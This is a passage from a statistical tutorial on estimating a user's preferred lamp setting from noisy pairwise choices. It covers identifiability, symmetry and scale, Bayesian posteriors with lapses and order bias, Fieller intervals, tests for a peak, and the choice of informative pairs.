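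Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that this can arise naturally. A person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery with a one-in-20 chance of paying 20. Their attitude to risk varies between occasions, and they take the sure payment 60 percent of the time. An analyst who assumes symmetric noise concludes that the sure payment has the higher utility. But the lottery's utility, averaged over all occasions, is higher by about 0.05, because its advantage is large when the person feels adventurous.

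The same conflict can arise with a lamp. Suppose the user's ideal setting is 5 on six evenings out of ten, and 9 on the other four, when the print is small. Setting 5 is the majority winner, because it beats any other setting on at least six evenings in ten. If the user's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from that evening's ideal, the setting with the highest average utility is 6.6, the mean of the ideals. The experimenter should report 5 if the aim is to please the user on most evenings, and 6.6 if the aim is to avoid very bad ones.

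If this user follows the distance rule each evening, they pick the upper setting every time when the midpoint is below 5, 40 percent of the time when it is between 5 and 9, and never when it is above 9. The flat stretch in the middle of the curve is a sign that the user has two ideals, but an experimenter who used only a few midpoints would probably miss it.

Order bias is a more common reason for noise to favour one side. If the brighter setting always comes second and the user tends to choose whatever comes second, the experimenter will mistake this bias for a preference for bright light. With constant noise, a bias that adds c to the log-odds of choosing the brighter setting moves the 50 percent crossing up by c/(2κd) for pairs d steps apart. With κ at 0.46 and c at 0.5, the error is 0.18 for pairs three steps apart and 0.54 for pairs one step apart. Showing each pair equally often in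 both orders removes this error. One order overstates the preference for the brighter setting and the other understates it, and under any symmetric link the user still chooses the better setting in a majority of the combined trials.

### What the choices leave open

An analyst cannot learn some facts about utility from pairwise choices, even with unlimited trials and noise that favors neither option. The number of such facts depends on what the analyst knows about the noise.

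| What the analyst knows about the noise | Changes to utility that choices can't detect |
|---|---|
| The link function and the amount of noise | Adding a constant |
| Only that the noise is the same for every pair | Adding a constant, or multiplying by a positive number |
| Only that the better option wins more than half the time | Any increasing transformation |

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, note the freedom in the first row for Bradley–Terry scores. Because of this freedom, choices can't show whether the user likes any of the settings. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) describes the second row, where the analyst doesn't know the distribution of the noise. Doubling every utility and every error leaves all the choices unchanged. In the third row, the choices give no information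 about the curvature of utility. A parabola centred on 6 and a tent with two straight, equally steep sides meeting at 6 rank the settings identically, so the analyst can't tell whether glare gets worse at a steady or a growing rate.

None of these changes moves the peak, so finding the best setting is easier than finding the utility function. *Recovering utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that the second task can fail even where theory says that only one utility function of a given kind fits a preference, because a sequence of functions that agree with ever more of the data can converge to the wrong one. The paper's main remedy is to study choices in which more is always better, such as larger payments, but that isn't true of a lamp's settings.

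Even when the peak is identifiable, a particular fitting method can miss it. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, warns that assuming the wrong link can bias the inferred rewards, and develops methods that leave the link unrestricted. Pukdee and colleagues show that when the Bradley–Terry model is false, its fit converges to the closest available approximation to the true choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Two experimenters could therefore study the same user with unlimited trials and report different peaks because they showed the pairs in different proportions.

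### At least two midpoints

A parabola with constant noise has two unknowns, x* and κ, and pairs that share one midpoint can determine only a combination of them. Suppose every planned pair is centred on 4, and d is the separation between its two settings. For a user with a κ of 0.1 and a peak at 5.5, the log-odds of choosing the upper setting are 2 × 0.1 × d × 1.5, or 0.3d. For a user with a κ of 0.05 and a peak at 7, they are 2 × 0.05 × d × 3, which is also 0.3d. The two users would therefore have the same probability of choosing the upper setting in every pair.

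Adding a pair with a different midpoint can distinguish the two users, but the number of trials needed depends on the midpoint. Both users pick 6 over 2 in 77 percent of trials. If the experimenter adds the pair 3 and 7, centred on 5, the first user picks 7 in 60 percent of trials and the second in 69 percent. An 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the 5 percent significance level requires about 200 trials. With the pair 5 and 9, centred on 7, the first user picks 9 in 23 percent of trials and the second in 50 percent, and about 25 trials are enough.

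*One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule for identifying an ideal point and the weights that turn distance into preference. Each comparison supplies one linear equation. On a single dial, the equation for a pair a and b has the coefficients a² − b² and a − b, whose ratio is a + b, or twice the pair's midpoint. Two equations are therefore independent exactly when their pairs have different midpoints. At least three levels are necessary, because two levels form only one pair. This rule assumes that the analyst observes exact differences in squared distance, but choice percentages supply the same information if the link is known and repetitions are unlimited.

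### Midpoints on both sides of the peak

Two midpoints on the same side of the peak satisfy this rule, but the estimate then depends on extrapolation. For example, a user with κ at 0.1 and a peak at 8 picks 4 over 2 in 88 percent of trials and 6 over 4 in 77 percent. The log-odds of picking the higher setting fall from 2.0 to 1.2 as the midpoint rises from 3 to 5. If they keep falling at this rate, they reach zero at 8, the true peak.

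The same percentages give a peak of 8.3 if the analyst uses a normal link instead, and 7.5 if the analyst uses a logistic link but assumes that the user lapses in a tenth of trials. If utility flattens far from the peak at an unknown rate, the two percentages can't determine the peak, because there are three unknowns. Without assuming a specific curve, the analyst can conclude from these two pairs only that the peak is above 5.

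Pairs on both sides of the peak avoid the difficulty. The same user picks 8 over 6 in 60 percent of trials and 10 over 8 in 40 percent. The pairs' midpoints are 7 and 9, and the estimated chance of picking the larger value crosses 50 percent halfway between them, at 8, under a logistic link, a normal link or any lapse rate. If the analyst assumes only that this chance falls as the midpoint rises, the peak is between 7 and 9, and pairs with midpoints closer to 8 would narrow the range.

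Gaps in the range matter for a similar reason. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* gives an example in which the data can't determine some of the differences between the options' scores because a measured feature of the comparisons never takes a value between −2 and 2. In the lamp experiment, the link may be unknown and the pairs may have only the midpoints 3 and 8. If the user then prefers the upper setting at 3 and the lower setting at 8, the peak could be anywhere between 3 and 8.

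Bracketing isn't always possible. If the user wants the lamp brighter than it can go, they choose the brighter setting in every comparison, and the experimenter learns only that the peak is near or beyond the end of the dial. That is enough to set this lamp, but not to decide how bright a replacement should be.

### Equal slopes on both sides

The midpoint of an evenly matched pair is the peak only if utility falls equally fast in both directions. Suppose a user's peak is 5, and utility falls by 1 for each step below it and by 3 for each step above. Setting 1 has a utility of −4 relative to the peak and setting 7 has −6, so the user prefers 1. An analyst who assumes symmetry will conclude that the peak is below 4, the midpoint of the pair.

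This user is indifferent between two settings when the lower one is three times as far from the peak as the upper one. For a pair with separation d, the crossing is therefore at 5 − d/4, which is 3.5 for pairs six steps apart, 4.5 for pairs two steps apart and 4.75 for pairs one step apart.

The experimenter can use the drift to test for symmetry by finding the crossing once with wide pairs and once with narrow ones. If the two crossings differ by more than chance would explain, symmetry is in doubt. In this example, extending the line through 3.5 and 4.5 to a separation of zero gives the true peak of 5. If utility is rounded at the top instead of pointed, the error shrinks faster, to about a quarter each time the separation halves. But narrower pairs require more trials. Under constant noise, halving the separation about quadruples the number needed to locate the crossing equally well. Uncorrected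 order bias also makes the crossing drift, but it shifts the crossing most for narrow pairs, whereas lopsided utility shifts it most for wide ones.

An analyst who doesn't want to assume symmetry can assume only single-peakedness, but each choice then narrows the peak's location much less. If a person prefers a to a higher level b, the peak must be below b, since otherwise utility would rise from a to b and the person would prefer b. The peak could be anywhere below b, including between a and b. A preference for 4 over 7 therefore puts the peak below 7, whereas the distance rule would put it below 5.5.

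Kalandrakis (2010), in *Rationalizable voting*, derives the full set of such restrictions for a voter who chooses between policies at known positions and makes no mistakes. In one dimension, checking the choices singly and two at a time is enough. A single choice limits where the peak can be, and two choices together can rule out every peak. For example, picking 1 over 7 and picking 8 over 2 are each compatible with a peak at 5, but no peak is compatible with both. If the peak were between 2 and 7, 2 would be better than 1 and 7 better than 8, so 1 would be better than 7, 7 better than 8, 8 better than 2, and 2 better than 1.

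Kalandrakis also proves that if the analyst doesn't know where the policies are, any set of ideal points is consistent with any voting record, even in one dimension, because the analyst can choose policy positions that make them fit. This result doesn't apply to the lamp experiment, where the experimenter knows the positions from the numbers on the dial.

Under single-peakedness alone, the analyst can conclude from the best tested setting only that the peak lies between that setting's two neighbours. Narrowing the interval requires comparisons between settings close to the peak, where the user's preferences are weak. With a peak at 6 and κ at 0.46, the user picks 6 over 7 in 61 percent of trials, and about 150 trials would show reliably that 6 is better. The user picks 6 over 6.5 in only 53 percent of trials, so showing the same for that pair would take about 2,400. If the analyst can trust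 symmetry, about ten well-placed choices between settings three steps apart could locate the peak to within about half a step. Some assumption about the slopes is therefore hard to avoid in a session of ordinary length, and it is better to test the assumption than to do without it.

### The scale on which slopes are equal

Symmetry also depends on the scale the experimenter uses. Suppose a reader is indifferent between an answer of 100 words and one of 400. On a scale of words, the midpoint is 250. On a logarithmic scale, where equal steps multiply the length by equal amounts, the midpoint is 200, because 200 is twice 100 and half of 400. Applying the distance rule correctly to the same choices therefore gives two estimates of the preferred length that differ by 50 words.

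Single-peakedness doesn't have this problem, because stretching or compressing a scale keeps the levels in order. A utility that rises and then falls still does so. Kalandrakis makes a related point about concavity, meaning that each further step towards the peak brings a smaller gain than the last. A utility can be concave on one scale and not on another, and no finite set of choices at known positions can distinguish a concave utility from one that is merely single-peaked.

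Unequal slopes and the wrong scale are the same problem. Stretching the lamp's dial threefold above 5 would make the lopsided utility in the last example symmetric. The test with wide and narrow pairs can therefore help to choose a scale. Suppose the reader is also indifferent between 50 and 800 words, and between 160 and 250. In words, the midpoints fall from 425 to 250 to 205 as the pairs narrow. On the logarithmic scale all three are at 200, which is good evidence for using logarithms. With only the pair of 160 and 250, the choice of scale would matter much less, because that pair's midpoints on the two scales differ by only five words.

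If the experimenter has no time for this test, it makes sense to compute the peak on each plausible scale. A large difference between two estimates is a reason to use the remaining trials for narrower pairs around them.

### More than one dial

Many lamps let the user adjust the warmth of the light as well as its brightness, and the best brightness may depend on the warmth. Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, handle this by replacing the squared distance on one dial with

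(x − u)ᵀM(x − u)

where x lists the settings of all the dials, u is the ideal point, and the matrix M records how much each dial matters and how the dials interact. They prove that, for a given M, the ideal point is identifiable if and only if M is strictly positive definite. In practical terms, moving away from the ideal in any direction must make things worse.

The condition fails if the user doesn't care about one of the dials, and it can fail even when every dial matters. Suppose two lamps light the same desk and the user cares only that their settings add up to 10. Then 4 and 6 are ideal, and so are 7 and 3, and comparisons can't distinguish between them. Xu and Davenport observe that the part of the ideal point that choices can't reveal doesn't affect preferences. An experimenter who only wants to please the user can therefore pick any ideal combination. Multiplying M by a positive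 number doesn't move the ideal point, just as changing κ doesn't move it on a single dial.

Some sets of pairs can't reveal the ideal point even when M meets the condition. If the pairs differ only in brightness and the two dials don't interact, the choices contain no information about warmth. Canal and colleagues describe a less obvious case, in which all the options are equally far from any ideal point that has the same value on every dial. For example, suppose two dials are equally important and a person compares settings (1, 0) and (0, 1). They are equally likely to choose either one, whether their ideal is (2, 2) or (8, 8).

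When M is also unknown, one person must make at least d(d + 3)/2 comparisons, where d is now the number of dials. That is two for one dial, five for two and 65 for ten, and noise raises these numbers. If people share the same M, the comparisons needed to learn it can be divided among them. However, *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) shows that in general d or fewer comparisons per person reveal nothing about M, however many people take part.

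Fitting an ideal-point model can also produce a peak where none exists. Xu and Davenport fitted their model to 3,333 comparisons among 100 applicants to a doctoral programme, using test scores, grades and ratings of recommendation letters. They expected the ideal applicant to have the highest possible value on every measure, but the fitted ideal verbal test score was 158, when the maximum was 170. They attribute such results to criteria missing from the data, since many rejected applicants had higher average test scores than some who won fellowships. An experimenter who controls the options can guard against this by varying one attribute at a time and comparing the estimated peak directly with values on both sides, including the ends of the range.

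## Computing the posterior for the peak from a set of choices

A new user of the lamp, less consistent than the earlier ones, compares each of four pairs of settings 20 times. The experimenter shows the brighter setting second in half the trials of each pair.

| Pair | Midpoint | Times the user picked the upper setting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 6 | 4 | 15 of 20 |
| 3 and 7 | 5 | 12 of 20 |
| 4 and 8 | 6 | 8 of 20 |
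| 5 and 9 | 7 | 5 of 20 |

The user prefers the upper setting when the pair's midpoint is 4 or 5 and the lower one when it is 6 or 7, so the peak is probably near 5.5. Because every pair is four steps apart, constant and normalized noise give the same estimate. To find out how uncertain the estimate is, the experimenter sets priors, writes down the probability of the choices, computes the posterior, then summarises and checks it.

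### Priors for the peak and the sensitivity

If nothing suggests that one setting is more likely than another, the prior for the peak can be uniform from 0 to 10. This rules out a user who wants more light than the lamp can give, because the posterior is zero wherever the prior is zero. If such users are plausible, the prior's range should extend past the ends of the dial.

It is easier for most people to say how consistent they expect a user to be than to give a value for κ. If a pair of settings is four steps apart and its midpoint is one step below the peak, the log-odds of picking the upper setting are 8κ. A log-normal prior for κ with a median of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale puts κ between 0.014 and 0.71 with 95 percent probability. The user would then pick the upper setting in between 53 and 99.7 percent of trials, a range that covers almost anyone. Kuss and colleagues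 recommend checking a prior this way, by drawing values from it and looking at the behaviour they imply.

Earlier data can also supply a prior. *Bayesian hierarchical models and prior elicitation for fitting psychometric functions* (Mezzetti, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) describes the power prior, which raises the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.5, 80 choices from last month count as much as 40 new ones. The analyst can choose the power by judgment and try several values, or put a prior on it.

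### The likelihood, with lapses and order bias

For a pair with lower level a and upper level b, the probability of each choice is

P(b over a) = λ/2 + (1 − λ) / (1 + e^−η), with η = 2κd(x* − m) + co

The first term of η is the formula for a parabola with constant noise. The lapse rate is λ, and a user who lapses picks either setting with equal probability. The order bias is c, in log-odds, and o is 1 if the upper setting comes second and −1 if it comes first, so a positive c makes the user more likely to pick the second setting. The likelihood is the product over all trials of P if the user picked the upper setting and 1 − P if they picked the lower.

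Lapses of this kind don't move the point where the user is equally likely to choose either option. If the probability without lapses is 0.5, the probability with lapses is λ/2 + (1 − λ)/2, which is also 0.5. Everywhere else, lapses multiply the probability's distance from 0.5 by 1 − λ. This flattens the curve, so an analyst who ignores lapses will underestimate κ. Assuming a lapse rate of 10 percent for the new user raises the estimate of κ from 0.093 to 0.106 but leaves the estimated peak at 5.5 and its standard error at 0.33.

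That reassurance depends on lapses favouring neither response and on having midpoints on both sides of the peak. In *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative psychometric functions with lapses*, Bak and Pillow (2018) allow an inattentive observer to favour some responses over others. Suppose the lamp's user always presses the right-hand key when distracted, and the brighter setting is always on the right. A lapse rate of 10 percent then moves the crossing up by 0.3. Randomising which side the brighter setting appears on prevents this shift.

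The choices usually contain little information about the lapse rate, λ. Kuss and colleagues simulated 360 trials of a detection task, and their posterior for λ looked much like the prior. They favour a prior with a mean of about 4 percent and a peak at 2 percent. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026) uses a uniform prior from 0 to 6 percent in a similar task. With many participants, the data can help set the prior's upper limit. *Reading ability and phoneme categorization* describes fitting 261 blocks of 70 trials under 11 priors, which capped the lapse rate at values from 0 to 50 percent, and choosing among the priors by how well each predicted answers left out of the fit.

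A high lapse rate may also mean that the task isn't worth the user's effort. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) assumes that people pay attention when the reward justifies the effort. In its analysis, the fitted lower lapse rate fell from 0.208 to 0.009 as the incentives grew, while the threshold stayed about the same in a symmetric task.

Order bias is a more serious problem than lapses because, if the brighter setting always comes second, it raises the estimated peak by c/(2κd). If κ is 0.1 and c is 0.4, the user picks the second of two equally good settings 60 percent of the time. With pairs four steps apart, the estimated peak is then 0.5 too high, for example 6 instead of 5.5.

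Adding c to the model doesn't help when every pair has the same separation and the same order, because raising the peak by 0.5 and lowering c by 0.4 leaves every choice probability unchanged. The posterior for the peak then depends on the prior for c. A normal prior for c with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 would increase the uncertainty about the new user's peak from 0.33 to about 0.75. If each pair appears equally often in both orders, the experimenter can estimate c to within about 0.24 from the same 80 trials, and the uncertainty about the peak stays at 0.33.

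Balancing the order is common practice. In *Amputee perception of prosthetic ankle stiffness during locomotion*, each participant compared nine stiffnesses with a reference eight times each, and the reference came first in half of the 72 trials. The bias can also differ between people. *Modelling time-order effects in haptic perception with a Bayesian dynamical framework* (2026) attributes the direction of the effect in touch comparisons to each person's expectations about the stimuli, so it is safer to centre the prior for c on zero and estimate c separately for each user. The software described in *Bayesian Paired Comparison with the bpcs package* (Mattos and Ramos, 2021) adds such a term to the Bradley–Terry model.

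### Computing the posterior on a grid

To keep the arithmetic visible, set λ and c to zero. For a peak of 5.5 and a κ of 0.1, the model gives probabilities of 0.77, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.23 for picking the upper setting in the four pairs. The likelihood of the data is

0.77¹⁵ × 0.23⁵ × 0.60¹² × 0.40⁸ × 0.40⁸ × 0.60¹² × 0.23⁵ × 0.77¹⁵

The experimenter repeats this for other combinations of peak and κ. The first three rows of the table give the likelihoods of 15 combinations, each as a percentage of the largest of them. The last two rows give posteriors for the peak. For each, the experimenter adds up the likelihoods in each column, multiplies the sum by the prior probability of that peak, and rescales the row to total 100 percent. The calculation assumes that the three values of κ are equally likely beforehand.

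| | Peak 4.5 | Peak 5 | Peak 5.5 | Peak 6 | Peak 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ = 0.05 | 7 | 21 | 31 | 21 | 7 |
| κ = 0.10 | 0.5 | 26 | 100 | 26 | 0.5 |
| κ = 0.15 | 0 | 1 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Posterior, uniform prior | 3 | 19 | 57 | 19 | 3 |
| Posterior, prior centred on 7 | 0 | 7 | 53 | 33 | 7 |

The last row uses a normal prior with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, which an experimenter might choose if earlier users liked brighter light. This prior raises the probability of a peak at 6 from 19 to 33 percent, but 5.5 remains the most likely value.

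The top row shows that a peak at 6.5 is about a fifth as likely as one at 5.5 if κ is 0.05, but 1/200 as likely if κ is 0.1. An analyst who fixed κ at its best estimate would ignore the uncertainty in κ and so be too confident about the peak.

A real grid is finer, perhaps 200 values of the peak and 100 of κ, which a computer handles almost instantly. Adding 20 lapse rates and 40 order biases brings the grid to 16 million combinations, and more parameters soon make it impractical. Barthelmé and Mamassian (2008), in *A flexible Bayesian method for adaptive measurement in psychophysics*, also warn of problems when the parameter values lie near the grid's edges. They replace the posterior with a normal distribution centred on its highest point, which is fast and works well if the posterior has one roughly symmetric hump. Kuss and colleagues avoid this approximation because it can be inaccurate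 in the tails.

They instead use Markov chain Monte Carlo to draw samples from the posterior. The basic algorithm starts at some combination of parameters and proposes a random step to another. It takes the step if the new combination has a higher posterior probability. If the new combination is only a third as probable, it takes the step one time in three and otherwise stays where it is. In the long run, the chain spends time in each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability. The algorithm uses only ratios of probabilities, so it doesn't have to sum them over the whole grid.

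The samples are unreliable if the chain hasn't explored the whole posterior. Mattos and Ramos advise running several chains and comparing them with the R-hat statistic, which is close to 1 when the chains give similar results. They ask for a value below 1.01, while Mezzetti and colleagues accept anything within 0.1 of 1. Successive samples resemble each other, so the analyst should also check the effective sample size, which is the number of independent samples that would be equally informative. Mattos and Ramos suggest that 200 are enough to estimate a mean, but the ends of an interval need more.

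### Summarising the posterior

With the uniform prior for the peak and the log-normal prior for κ, the new user's posterior has a median of 5.5. There is a 77 percent probability that the peak is between 5 and 6, and a 95 percent probability that it is between about 4.5 and 6.5. Using the prior centred on 7 moves the mean from 5.5 to about 5.8.

Maximum likelihood picks the parameters that make the choices most probable, without using a prior. The estimates are 5.5 for the peak, with a standard error of 0.33, and 0.093 for κ. The usual 95 percent interval for the peak, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from 4.9 to 6.1. It is narrower than the Bayesian interval because it leaves out most of the extra uncertainty from not knowing κ.

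The two kinds of interval also mean different things. The Bayesian one contains the peak with 95 percent probability, given the model and the priors. The other comes from a procedure that should capture the true peak in 95 percent of repeated experiments. Kuss and colleagues tested whether Bayesian intervals also capture the true value at their stated rate over repeated experiments. They simulated observers with a known threshold in a two-choice detection task, generating 1,000 data sets for each combination of trial count (90, 360 or 900) and lapse rate (5 or 15 percent). For each data set, they computed one 90 percent interval by Markov chain Monte Carlo and another by the bootstrap, which refits the curve to many artificial data sets generated from the original fit.

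With 90 trials and 5 percent lapses, the bootstrap intervals contained the true threshold 78.3 percent of the time and the Bayesian intervals 91.1 percent. With 15 percent lapses, they contained it 70.7 and 92.2 percent of the time. The Bayesian intervals were wider at 90 trials, but at 900 trials they were narrower and still more accurate. This is good evidence for the Bayesian method in short sessions, although the simulations gave it some information about the lapse rate. Kuss and colleagues used a different lapse prior for each true lapse rate, reasoning that an experimenter would have a rough idea of it. They gave the bootstrap similar help by limiting the lapse rate it could fit. The Bayesian advantage may also be smaller when estimating a peak. In a detection task, lapses lower the top of the curve but not the bottom, where the observer is guessing anyway, so a wrong lapse rate can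 move the threshold.

### The peak as a ratio of regression coefficients

An analyst can also run the earlier logistic regression with a − b and a² − b² as the predictors, instead of d and d × m. If utility is βx + γx², then

log-odds of choosing a over b = β(a − b) + γ(a² − b²), with β = 2κx* and γ = −κ

For the new user, β is 1.02 and γ is −0.093. The parabola peaks where its slope, β + 2γx, equals zero, which is at x = −β/(2γ) = 1.02/0.186 ≈ 5.5. The package by Mattos and Ramos fits this model if the analyst enters each setting's level and squared level as its features.

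Placing priors on β and γ instead of on x* and κ can have odd results. The package gives every coefficient the same normal prior, centred on zero, so Mattos and Ramos warn that the features should have similar ranges. An analyst who entered the raw dial settings anyway would be assuming a 50 percent chance that the peak is between −0.5 and 0.5, and less than a 2 percent chance that it is between 4 and 7. Flat priors also cause problems. Kuss and colleagues show that flat priors on a curve's slope and intercept strongly favour very steep curves. Mezzetti and colleagues rewrite their model so that the 50 percent point has its own prior, and using x* and κ here does the same for the peak.

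The ratio also causes trouble without priors, because dividing by a number that might be zero can give almost any value. The standard error of 0.33 comes from the delta method, which assumes that small errors in β and γ change the ratio in proportion. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, explains a safer method that the statistician Edgar Fieller published in 1940. For the lamp, this method tests whether the estimated slope at each candidate peak x, β + 2γx, differs significantly from zero. The interval consists of all the candidates where it doesn't. For the 80 choices, the 95 percent Fieller interval runs from 4.7 to 6.3.

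Suppose the session had only five trials per pair, and the user picked the upper setting 4, 3, 2 and 1 times. The estimated peak is again 5.5, and κ is 0.114 with a standard error of 0.061. The delta method gives a 95 percent interval from 4.4 to 6.6, but the Fieller interval includes every number, on or off the dial. Because κ isn't significantly different from zero at this level, the utility might be a straight line with its peak infinitely far away. The 90 percent Fieller interval is finite, from 3.6 to 7.4, so the 20 choices contain some information about the peak, but not enough to bound it at 95 percent confidence.

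The interval for a ratio is sometimes infinite, and Franz argues that no better method is available. Any procedure that always gives finite limits for a ratio can fall short of its stated confidence by an arbitrarily large amount. Reporting only the experiments that happen to give finite intervals has the same effect. *Frequentist Analogues of Priors and Posteriors* (2026) discusses an economic study of Norway whose 95 percent interval for a ratio covered every possible value. It calls this an embarrassing conceptual problem, since such an interval is certain to contain the true value.

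Lye and Hirschberg (2004) simulated typical quadratic regressions and found that Fieller intervals can contain the true turning point far more reliably than delta intervals, unless the data determine the squared term very precisely. Plassmann and Khanna (2007) also warn against the delta method, after comparing it with the exact distribution of the turning point and with Markov chain Monte Carlo on income and pollution data. For the lamp, the delta method is adequate when κ is many standard errors from zero. With the 80 choices, κ is 3.2 standard errors from zero, and the delta interval is already a little too narrow.

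### Checking that there is a peak

A Bayesian interval on a dial from 0 to 10 is always finite, so it is easy to miss when the data contain little information about the peak. Suppose a user tosses a coin on every trial and happens to pick the upper setting 10 times out of 20 for each pair. If the prior for the peak is normal with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the posterior has a mean of 5.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8. If an experimenter reported this posterior without the prior, readers could think the choices had revealed the user's peak. The shift towards 5.5 comes from the choice of pairs. For any positive κ, the model fits the coin tosses best when the peak is as close as possible to all four midpoints, which are centred on 5.5.

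The sign of κ needs a separate check. If the user had picked the upper setting 5, 8, 12 and 15 times instead of 15, 12, 8 and 5, both regression coefficients would change sign and the ratio would still be 5.5, with the same standard error. But κ would be −0.093, and 5.5 would be the setting the user likes least. Someone who wants a dim light for films or a bright one for reading might choose like this. A prior that allows only positive κ hides the problem, so it helps to run the plain regression first.

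Even a clearly positive κ doesn't prove there is a peak, because a parabola fitted to utility that rises and then levels off will also turn downwards. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, simulated many relationships without a turning point and called the false-positive rate of quadratic regression "comically high". It recommends fitting one line to the low values and another to the high values, and checking that they slope in opposite directions.

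Lind and Mehlum (2007), in *With or Without U?*, keep the parabola but require its slope to be significantly positive at the low end of the range and significantly negative at the high end. Testing each end at the 5 percent level is equivalent to checking that the 90 percent Fieller interval lies inside the range. In their example of income and inequality across 29 countries, the squared term was 2.9 standard errors from zero, but the slope at the high end was only 1.85. The peak passed the test, but by a smaller margin than the squared term suggested.

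The lamp's midpoints run from 4 to 7. The 90 percent Fieller interval for the 80 choices, 4.9 to 6.1, lies inside this range, so the user passes the test. The 20-trial version fails because its interval, 3.6 to 7.4, extends beyond the range. The test relies on the parabola, but the raw choices can be checked without it. The user picked 6 over 2 and 5 over 9, in 15 of 20 trials each. For each pair, someone indifferent between the settings would pick the one this user preferred at least 15 times in only 2 percent of sessions. No utility that only rises, only falls or levels off could produce both preferences.

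The experimenter should then compare the fitted percentages with the observed ones. Here the model predicts 75, 59, 41 and 25 percent, and the observed values are 75, 60, 40 and 25. The fit is very close, but with only one separation it doesn't test whether the two slopes are equal. Finally, the experimenter should repeat the analysis with different priors. If the peak moves a lot, the session was too short. In a contrast-discrimination experiment with 650 trials, Kuss and colleagues found that replacing their priors with flat ones hardly moved the threshold but substantially changed the lapse rate and the width of the curve.

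### Comparing preference curves of different shapes

An analyst can also test for a peak by fitting curves with and without one and comparing them. Hirose, Nishikawa and colleagues (2020) did this for the movement of a robotic hand in *Integrated jerk as an indicator of affinity for artificial agent kinematics*. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so a movement with less jerk looks smoother. The researchers animated an index finger closing towards the thumb in nine versions, from the smoothest possible movement to a very shaky one. Participants saw two versions side by side and chose the more natural. Each participant made 72 choices, seeing all 36 pairs in both left-right orders. Twenty-two people did this on a laptop, and nine others did it in virtual reality, where they could move the hand around.

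Hirose and colleagues first estimated a Bradley–Terry score for each version. On the laptop, the second-smoothest version, which had about as much jerk as a human finger, scored highest. In virtual reality, the third-smoothest did. But neighbouring versions scored too similarly to say which was best.

They then fitted three curves relating preference to jerk. In the first, preference keeps rising as the movement gets smoother. In the second, it rises and levels off, and in the third, it rises and then falls at the same rate. They compared the curves using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one model divided by the probability under another, with each probability averaged over the prior on that model's parameters.

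On the laptop, the data favoured the levelling curve over the steady rise by a factor of 8.3, and the peaked curve over the steady rise by 5.6. They barely distinguished the levelling curve from the peaked one. In virtual reality, the data favoured the peaked curve over the levelling curve by a factor of about 79,000. The article's table also gives a factor of over a million for the levelling curve against the steady rise in virtual reality, but its text describes that difference as barely worth mentioning, so this comparison is hard to interpret.

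Among these three curves, the virtual-reality result is strong evidence for a peak, but not for its exact position. Hirose and colleagues required the turning point to be in the smoother part of the range, so at most three of the nine versions could be smoother than it. The evidence that preference falls after the peak therefore comes from very few levels, and researchers can't add levels beyond the smoothest movement. The assumption of equal slopes is also hard to test with so few points. Where more levels are available, an analyst can use a Gaussian process instead of choosing among fixed shapes, assuming only that similar levels have similar utilities.

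## Choosing which pair to show next

The 80 choices in the last example gave an estimate of 5.5 for the user's peak, with a standard error of 0.33. The same number of choices between other pairs could have given a much better or much worse estimate. An experimenter can work out in advance how much each pair is likely to reveal about the peak, and use the answers so far to choose the next pair.

### How much one answer reveals

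An answer is informative about the peak if a small change in the peak would noticeably change the probability of that answer. Fisher information measures this. For a choice between two options, it is the squared rate at which the log-odds change with x*, multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the upper setting. Under constant noise the log-odds are 2κd(x* − m), so they change by 2κd for each step that the peak moves. The information in one trial is therefore

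4κ²d²p(1 − p)

The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 1/4, when the user is equally likely to pick either setting, which happens when the midpoint is at the peak. The information from that trial is then κ²d². Information adds up over trials, and if the midpoints are balanced around the peak, the standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(total information).

If κ is 0.1 and the peak is at 5.5, a pair four steps apart and centred on the peak gives 0.16 units of information per trial, so about 57 such trials would bring the standard error down to 0.33. The same precision would take about 920 trials with settings one step apart, and about 11 with 1 and 10, the widest pair centred on 5.5.

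These figures assume that the pairs are already centred on the peak. If the midpoint is two steps off, the information from a pair nine steps apart falls from 0.81 to 0.08, because the user nearly always gives the same answer. For a pair four steps apart, it falls from 0.16 to 0.09. When the midpoint is a given distance from the peak, the most informative separation is the one at which the user picks the better setting 92 percent of the time. With κ at 0.1, that separation is six steps if the midpoint is two steps off, and four if it is three steps off. If noise is constant, it makes sense to start with moderate separations and widen them as the estimate improves.

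### The best separation depends on the noise

Under normalized noise the log-odds are k₀(x* − m), so the information is k₀²p(1 − p), which doesn't depend on the separation. Under decaying noise, the loss of reliability eventually outweighs the benefit of a wider pair. The table shows the information per trial when the midpoint is at the peak, relative to a pair three steps apart. It uses the e^(−d/3) version of decaying noise and a bell-shaped utility with a width of 2.

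| Separation | Constant noise | Normalized noise or wandering peak | Decaying noise | Flattening utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

An experimenter who doesn't know which column applies can use pairs about four steps apart. This spacing is close to the best for the last two columns. Under constant noise, it gives only a fifth of the information that pairs nine steps apart would give, but those wider pairs lose even more if the noise decays or the utility flattens.

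### Why nearby settings reveal so little

Comparing settings close to the peak tells the experimenter little, even though these are the ones the experimenter has to decide between, because the user barely distinguishes them. With κ at 0.1, a setting that misses the peak by 0.33 has a utility only 0.1 × 0.33² = 0.011 lower, so the user picks the true peak over this setting in 50.3 percent of trials. Detecting that preference at the 5 percent significance level with 80 percent probability would take roughly 265,000 trials, or about 15 days without a break at five seconds per trial.

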